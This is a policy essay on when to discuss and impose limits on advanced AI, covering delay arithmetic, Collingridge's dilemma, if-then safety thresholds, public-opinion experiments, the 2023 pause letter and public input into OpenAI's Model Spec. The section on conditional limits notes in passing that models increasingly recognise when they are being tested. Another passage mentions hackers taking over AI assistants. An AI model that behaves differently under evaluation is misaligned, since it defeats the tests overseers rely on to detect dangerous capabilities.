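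Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that demands for evidence can become an excuse for delay. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for more evidence helped industries play down the danger and put off regulation. They want the first AI rules to help people identify and study risks. The danger was real in both of their examples, so these can't show how often a demand for evidence has prevented a bad rule. But their proposal is sensible even if AI turns out to be fairly safe, because people would learn that from the evidence too.

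The damage from waiting also depends on how a harm spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that if a harm grows exponentially, the damage from delay multiplies, while the burden of acting early often only adds up. A harm that doubles every month is 64 times as large after six months, whereas six months of extra testing costs about six times as much as one month. The paper therefore recommends that regulators sometimes act on interim results, for instance when testers trying to misuse a model find a dangerous capability before they finish. This argument is strong for malicious software that copies itself, and weaker for harms that grow slowly and that people can undo.

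### Why no agreed alarm may sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that people who plan to act once they get a clear signal that AGI is near will never get one.

He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students placed with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

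Yudkowsky attributes this to people looking at how others are reacting and not wanting to seem foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing. He predicted that signs of AGI would always be more like smoke. When a computer beats the world chess champion, people can conclude that AI has made great progress or that chess was easier than they thought.

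Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the AI experts agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

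Wright and Fermi are memorable examples because they were so wrong, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that many people who said "fifty years" long before either invention were right. The examples show that an expert's sense that an invention is far off is poor evidence, but not that AGI is near. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls. In the delay model, the danger likewise looks no closer until it arrives.

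Another reader objected that people respond to fire alarms because schools drilled them to. Governments could likewise choose a signal for AI in advance and practise the response. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this with their biological thresholds. So alarms can work for specific dangers if someone has already decided how to respond.

For AI as a whole, Yudkowsky's prediction has held up well so far. Sarma and colleagues observe that although AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Even METR's November report on Anthropic did not lead well-informed people to agree on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

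### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980. In a technology's early stages, when society can still control it, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

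Waiting delays limits and also makes them harder to impose, because companies, workers and customers come to depend on the technology and defend it. In the delay model, L, the time needed to impose limits, therefore grows as people wait. If limits would take three years to impose starting now, and each year of delay adds six months, a two-year delay postpones them by three years. At a 10% yearly chance of danger, the chance that the delay matters would be 20%, compared with 14% if L stayed at three years.

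Collingridge's dilemma has proved less disabling than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds many successes. Regulators were able to clean up cars even after millions of dirty ones were on the road, because they understood how the pollution worked. Accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power are rare and complicated, but competent organisations run both industries and can build in several layers of protection.

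But letting regulation catch up later works only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage happens in the meantime. The article also finds that regulators struggle most with newly discovered kinds of risk, and with technologies whose capabilities are widespread and poorly defined. AI has both problems. Regulators do have an advantage with AI, because training the largest models takes huge data centres, which only a few companies have. They mostly lose that advantage when a developer releases a model for anyone to download, so control is much easier before release than after.

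Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. He wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct and to keep several technical options available. For AI, this could mean laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and public services that can switch models if a regulator withdraws the one they use.

### The case for waiting

Critics of early regulation think laws are often much harder to correct than Collingridge would have liked. *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay on California's SB 1047, called the bill premature. It argued that if legislators waited until catastrophic risks were more clearly demonstrated, they could write a rule for the most likely dangers. The same evidence would probably prompt action by the federal government, which the essay described as better suited to the job than California.

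Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that too little was known about the technology and its economics to govern it well, and that with bad early rules we might "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". An article in Lawfare likewise argues that legal mistakes are hard to correct and can shift investment from experiments to compliance.

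There is good evidence that early rules can miss their target. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht recalls that the EU AI Act's drafters repeatedly aimed at the technology of the day, which soon changed. He adds that the computing thresholds in SB 1047 would not have reliably classified the leading models a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model, which a training threshold also doesn't measure. A regulator with the power to update the threshold could help, but might struggle to keep up.

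The Dispatch applies the idea of a "real option", taken from finance, to regulation. A company that can invest now or later may gain by waiting to see how a market develops, and a government may similarly gain by keeping its regulatory options open.

The delay model can show how much better a rule has to become for waiting to be worthwhile. Suppose that a three-year limit has a 50% chance of fitting the danger if discussion starts now, and an 80% chance if people wait two years and learn more. At a 10% yearly chance of arrival, starting now produces a limit that is both in time and suitable 36% of the time (0.73 × 0.5), while waiting does so 47% of the time (0.59 × 0.8). At 25%, starting now is slightly better, at 21% against 19%. In general, waiting is better if

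(chance that the later rule fits) / (chance that the earlier rule fits) > 1 / (1 − p)^d

With these numbers, the break-even point is a yearly chance of about 21%, however long the limit takes to make. So the critics can be right even if the danger is only several years away, provided legislators would learn a lot by waiting two years.

But this comparison assumes that legislators who start now learn nothing along the way. If they revise their draft as evidence comes in, the earlier limit needs only a 65% chance of fitting to match the result of waiting at 10%. EU lawmakers revised their draft of the AI Act in this way after GPT-4 came out.

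The Institute for Law & AI adds that some criticisms of AI bills, such as vague wording and weak enforcement, would apply to any law, so legislators who accepted them all would never act. Early fears can also be badly misdirected, but that does not show that inaction is wise. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. The essay compares waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up, and argues that inaction is a decision that shapes society.

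Waiting also requires that the government be able to act later. *Radical Optionality* (Bullock 2026), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI and a co-author, argues that governments should build their capacity to regulate now because this takes a long time. The paper presents this as an alternative both to leaving AI to existing law and voluntary standards, and to restricting the most advanced models until developers prove them safe. The proposal also answers the argument from real options, because an option to regulate in 2030 is worth little to a government that will have nobody able to test a model then.

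### When the predicted year passes quietly

Early warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. Ord points out that experts who name a year may mean their median estimate, but most listeners take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expected such complaints in 2027, because many news outlets had presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction.

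Quiet years can be likely even when a warning is correct. If the danger has a 10% chance of arriving each year, there is a 73% chance that three years will pass without it. A listener who at first thinks yearly chances of 10% and 2% equally plausible should lower her probability for the 10% figure only from 50% to 44% after three quiet years. If the warning had instead been of a 50% yearly chance, her probability for that figure should fall to 12%. A few quiet years should therefore discredit a confident warning much more than a moderate one.

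After a false alarm, voters and journalists may ignore the next warning, even if the evidence for it is much better. Ord fears that people who work on AI risk could lose influence this way just before they need it. The pause letter's signatories partly avoided the problem in 2023 by not naming a year for any disaster, although their demand for a six-month pause may have led some readers to expect trouble within months.

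A warning is less likely to be proved wrong if it gives probabilities for several dates, as Kokotajlo's forecasts do, or if it names a capability instead of a year. For example, a 2023 warning that governments should act once a model can help a novice make a weapon would not be refuted if 2024 passed without incident.

### Limits that wait for a danger threshold

Under a conditional, or "if-then", commitment, specified safeguards take effect only when a model reaches a danger threshold. Legislators and companies can agree on the rule in advance, which is the slow part, and then need only enough time to run the tests and apply the safeguards. If the danger never arrives, companies pay for the tests but avoid most of the other costs. People who expect the danger in 2027 can therefore support the same commitment as people who expect it in 2050.

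Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced AI in 2025. Most efforts to manage these risks are still voluntary. A company that sets its own threshold can change it and decide for itself whether a model has reached it. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration is an example of this difficulty.

A conditional limit also fails if nobody detects the capability, and detection is getting harder as models get better at recognising tests. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need to test models before release. To do that, governments need access to the models and staff who understand the results.

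The threshold must also be low enough to leave time for a response. If safeguards take six months to install and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon recently has, the ability will grow about 3.2-fold before the safeguards are ready. The threshold would therefore have to be less than a third of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every seven months, the threshold could be slightly more than half the dangerous level.

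Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires", because people find it hard to specify thresholds in advance, argue about what they mean, and can't foresee the right response. They would rather have a government reassess its plans when it sees certain signals, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. This is sensible for broad changes whose consequences nobody understands. But officials can't put off an automatic response, which is an advantage when the danger is narrow and there is a good test for it, particularly if the response is easy to reverse, such as holding back a release for another month of testing.

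### Institutional reform without an early date

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for major changes to institutions, but their case doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent soon. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on those improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The 2026 essay, dated 10 November, also announced STABL, a nonprofit that will study AI's effects on society and what slows them down.

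Kapoor and colleagues criticise many AI executives for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle to change. They think some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption and therefore focus on slowing AI down. They also criticise people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to adapt to them.

In their example from medicine, an enthusiast predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic that trials are an obstacle, but then ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient.

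They accept that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, but oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on developers to make every model safe. In their view, society's resilience to harm is the most neglected defence and should become central. They take recursive self-improvement seriously, and plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research.

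Their position makes the case for an early discussion less dependent on forecasts. Institutions take so long to reform that the work may need to start now even if the greatest dangers are decades away, and the case would still hold if 2027 passed without major harm. But slow organisations delay useful applications more than they delay a criminal with a capable model. Reform may also come too late. If it takes ten years and the danger has a 25% chance of arriving each year, there is about a 94% chance that the danger will arrive first. Partial reform would still help, but governments would also need limits they could impose sooner.

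### Which limits to discuss first

The delay model gives a rough guide to priorities. The table shows the chance that a two-year delay causes a limit to come too late, depending on how long the limit takes to make.

| Yearly chance of danger | Median arrival | Six-month limit | Three-year limit | Ten-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 53% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 25% | 2.4 years | 38% | 18% | 2% |
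| 10% | 6.6 years | 18% | 14% | 7% |
| 2% | 34 years | 4% | 4% | 3% |

If the danger is likely to arrive within about two years, the first limits to discuss are those that need no new law or institution. Laboratories could report what their best internal models can do, protect those models against theft, and let governments test them before release. Governments and laboratories could also agree on which results would stop a training run or a release. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting at once with whatever people can do quickly, since many other preparations would not be ready in time. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed the drawback of acting fast without published criteria, so the criteria need discussion before the next emergency.

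If the danger is more likely to be five to ten years away, laws become much more useful. Legislators have time to require outside audits, set conditional limits on release, and let a regulator revise the thresholds as the technology changes. They still can't wait long, because if the danger has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a two-year delay is almost as damaging for a law that takes three years to enact as for a rule that takes six months.

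A timeline of several decades leaves time for treaties on how capable AI may become, and for the deeper institutional reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want. Rules about particular companies or training methods are less valuable, because both will probably change in that time. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before deciding how much help workers need, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

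Since nobody knows which timeline is right, fast limits should usually come first. At every yearly chance of the danger arriving in the table, delay is at least as likely to ruin a fast limit as a slower one, and if the danger is distant, the order makes little difference. Work on slower limits can't simply be put off, though, because a ten-year reform loses the most from delay when the yearly chance is around 9%, close to the rate implied by Erdil's sceptical forecast. Hiring people who can test models should be an early priority on any timeline, because every limit tied to a danger threshold depends on them.

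## What public discussion changes

The case for discussing limits early assumes that discussion helps produce them. Voters might demand rules, officials might learn which rules to write, and companies might have to answer awkward questions in public. In experiments on what voters want, researchers have found small effects at best. Evidence about officials and companies comes mostly from what happened after the pause letter.

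### Telling people that AI is close

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults to test whether a nearer date makes people more worried about AI and more willing to support government action. They published the results in *The Journal of Politics*, and Menon's university, UC Merced, announced them in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in jobs ranging from software engineer and legal clerk to teacher and nurse. Each of these groups was given a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the control group was given none. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about losing work. They also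 gave their views on policies such as universal basic income, limits on automation and public money for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for these policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry, perhaps because people found it more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read forecasts, they found that reading any forecast modestly increased concern about unemployment but did not change views on policy.

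The 2060 result doesn't prove that distant dates worry people more than near ones, since one group can differ clearly from the control group and another narrowly fail to, without the two differing clearly from each other. The experiment could also have missed small changes. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points between two of them on a yes-or-no question. The survey would probably not have detected a message that won over 3% of voters, although an effect of that size would be valuable to a campaign.

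The experiment was about losing jobs. People who are unmoved by a forecast of automation might react differently to one about biological weapons. None of the policies in the experiment restricted how capable a model may be or when a company may release it. Participants also read only one short text and answered immediately. Since 2023 people have had years of news, arguments with colleagues and their own use of the models, which no experimenter can withhold from a control group.

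Many participants may have already expected powerful AI soon. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two years. Someone who already expects it in 2025 has little reason to be alarmed by reading that it will arrive in 2026.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, write that warnings of extinction have similarly failed to produce sustained mobilisation. They attribute this to people being reluctant to think about death, struggling to grasp exponential growth, and seeing no connection between the warnings and their own lives. They argue that public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

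### Do future dangers crowd out present harms?

Some critics of the pause letter thought that talk of future models did damage. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, calling it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter ignored existing harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

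They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, including artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering disturbing content. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

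Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, on their blog AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the letter that misinformation, jobs and safety were major risks, but thought it had picked the speculative version of each. They worried about people trusting wrong answers rather than about machine-made propaganda. The news site CNET, for example, had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool. The letter raised the prospect of automating all jobs, but they pointed to power shifting from workers to companies, and to people who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. On safety, they feared that hackers would take over AI assistants with access to personal data, not that humans would lose control of civilisation. They argued that a pause on new models would address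 none of this, and that exaggerating what AI could do would help the companies selling it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this objection in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

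Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings compared with the control group. Asterisks mark changes that were still statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | February or May | June |
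|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). It didn't recur in June in a larger American sample. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four would look significant even if none were true. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

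The public can apparently worry about both. But parliaments have limited time to debate bills, newspapers have limited space, and a foundation can't spend the same research money on two dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that fears from science fiction had "diverted resources", and a survey of ordinary readers can't test that.

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI but not those for the most capable models. The critics had feared this order of priorities, though the EU may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction.

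The two sides also have more in common than they did in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor listed computer security among the present dangers that the letter neglected. By 2026 the best-documented danger from the newest models was also in computer security, as the Firefox tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Legislators worried about present dangers and those worried about newer models could now vote for the same security tests.

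### Does publicity speed up the race?

Another worry is that public discussion brings the danger closer by drawing money and talent into AI. OpenAI took this seriously before it released GPT-4. The forecasters it recruited thought that waiting another six months and using a quieter communications strategy than GPT-3's would each reduce the risk of a race. OpenAI released the model without the further wait. It also cautioned that keeping quiet may achieve little when anyone can easily try a new ability, probably with ChatGPT in mind, which had come out less than four months earlier.

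OpenAI published no figures from these forecasts and called its method experimental. It also asked about a company promoting its own product, and a warning from outsiders might have a different effect. But warnings can also work as advertising, because an official who hears that a technology could overpower humanity may want to have it first instead of stopping it. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful AI makes countries compete to develop and control it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

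ChatGPT is probably a much stronger advertisement for AI than public discussion of its dangers. Anyone could use it without having read about extinction, and OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competing products there. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, while no open letter is known to have led a company to do the same.

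Public debate may be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI. If it brings a limit on AI forward by a year and the danger forward by three months, society gains nine months. But if it attracts investors and produces no limit, society loses three months. Discussing specific tests and laws is therefore more likely to be worthwhile than talking generally about how powerful AI will be, which might interest investors more than legislators.

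### After the pause letter

No laboratory paused. If the *Wall Street Journal*'s later account is right, OpenAI began the GPT-5 project within about three months of the letter.

The heads of the laboratories did start to talk about the danger. On 30 May 2023, less than ten weeks after the letter, Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement was much easier for a chief executive to sign because it didn't call for anyone to stop their work.

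Governments also took up the subject. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that the risk of extinction from AI "went mainstream" that year, when Downing Street and a White House strategy document mentioned it. They disapproved because they thought the people controlling AI were a greater danger than the technology. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, notes that the European Parliament discussed the risk too, and that these discussions came before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. By then politicians in Brussels, Washington and California had also taken their first steps towards regulating the most capable models.

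It is hard to credit the letter with all this, because it came out four months after ChatGPT and eight days after GPT-4. Officials who acted later that year had seen the products as well as the warnings, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. Some of the letter's proposals appeared in later rules, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because others had suggested them earlier. In their 2021 paper, for instance, Gebru and her co-authors had already called for ways to tell synthetic media from real media.

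Two smaller effects are easier to trace. The letter prompted Altman to deny in April 2023 that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and a month later Senator Josh Hawley asked him in the Senate about a six-month pause like the one it had proposed. No law then required companies to disclose their training plans, so Altman publicly answered questions he could otherwise have ignored.

The early signatories who mainly wanted attention got it. Anyone who wanted time did not get any, at least not directly.

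### What the public wants

Polls suggest that limits on AI are already popular. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, 63% of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit interested in the moral status of AI, took part in that research. People also give up very little by supporting a ban on something that does not exist, and support might be lower for a rule that took away a product they use every day.

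More recent surveys have mostly asked about the economy. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents knew little about AI, were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs, and wanted the government to act. The study also recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org, which takes slightly more commitment than answering a survey question. Yet many people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it, and Boffa and colleagues began with the puzzle of why AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue.

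Karger and Kuusela (2026) compared the views of the public and experts, with funding from Open Philanthropy, which has also funded much of the work on AI risk. Experts strongly preferred targeted measures such as retraining. The public liked those too, but also supported a universal basic income and a government job guarantee. Experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they expected highly capable AI to change the economy in different ways, and much less because they expected it at different times. That fits Menon and Zhang's result, since a new date changes few people's views if their disagreement is about something else.

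Wording makes a large difference in such polls. TechRadar reported on an American poll in which most people thought AI was developing too fast. In it, 64% doubted that AI would benefit everybody, compared with 8% who thought it "very likely" to. That comparison overstates the gap, because it counts all the doubters but only the most confident believers. And a legislator can't tell from "too fast" whether people want a ban, a slower release or just more help finding a new job.

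Answers about when artificial general intelligence will arrive are even harder to interpret. The two-year median from 2023 left out everyone who answered that it would never come. If a third of respondents had said "never", the median would mean that only about a third of the whole sample expected it within two years. Those two years ended in 2025, and Metaculus users still put general AI about four years away in the second half of 2026. But the public does not always expect faster progress than other groups do. In the 2026 survey by Sacher and colleagues, American adults were far less likely than Anthropic's staff to expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

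If a majority already supports limits, persuading more people may be the least useful thing a discussion can do. Legislators also need to know which limit people would accept and how much they would give up for it. Polls about bans and basic incomes barely cover either question.

### Letting the public set a model's bounds

A month before GPT-4's release, OpenAI promised the public a more direct role in deciding how its models behave. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) distinguished defaults, which a model follows unless a user asks for something else, from hard bounds, which it must not cross whatever the user wants. The company wrote that "many decisions" about both should be made collectively, because setting all the rules alone would break its promise to avoid concentrating power.

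In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an early exercise intended for OpenAI. Participants chose between pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public and could add their own, according to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Almost 1,000 teams applied for the ten grants OpenAI offered for experiments with democratic methods.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that public views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A single consultation may therefore soon be out of date. People recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and the funded teams struggled to reach those with poor internet access. But agreement was possible even on divisive subjects. One team used a process designed to find common ground, and every guideline it produced with American participants, including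 those on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Participants also became more confident that the public could help guide AI.

Public input can change a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to follow principles that about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on. The model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks. This was an experiment, though, and no company had to adopt the public's version.

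OpenAI came closer to that in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of contested prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest as impractical or contrary to its principles.

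The 80% figure may make OpenAI look better than it should. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the rules. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final changes were what they had meant. In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset that records the values behind people's rankings, which should make it easier to spot misreadings of what people meant.

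The public had the least influence over the hard bounds. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a proposed change was less likely to succeed the higher the rule was in its hierarchy, and the rules that no user or developer can override are at the top. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many changes to public feedback, but people inside the company approve the final text. There are decent reasons to limit the public's influence. A thousand people ranking answers one at a time can't easily judge whether a rule would allow manipulation on a huge scale, and few would want a survey to relax the rules on weapons. Still, this gives the public much less say than the collective decisions OpenAI described in February 2023.

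The Model Spec also covers only how a finished model should behave. Dangerous capabilities come under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk. The people who ranked answers for the Model Spec that year had no part in that decision.
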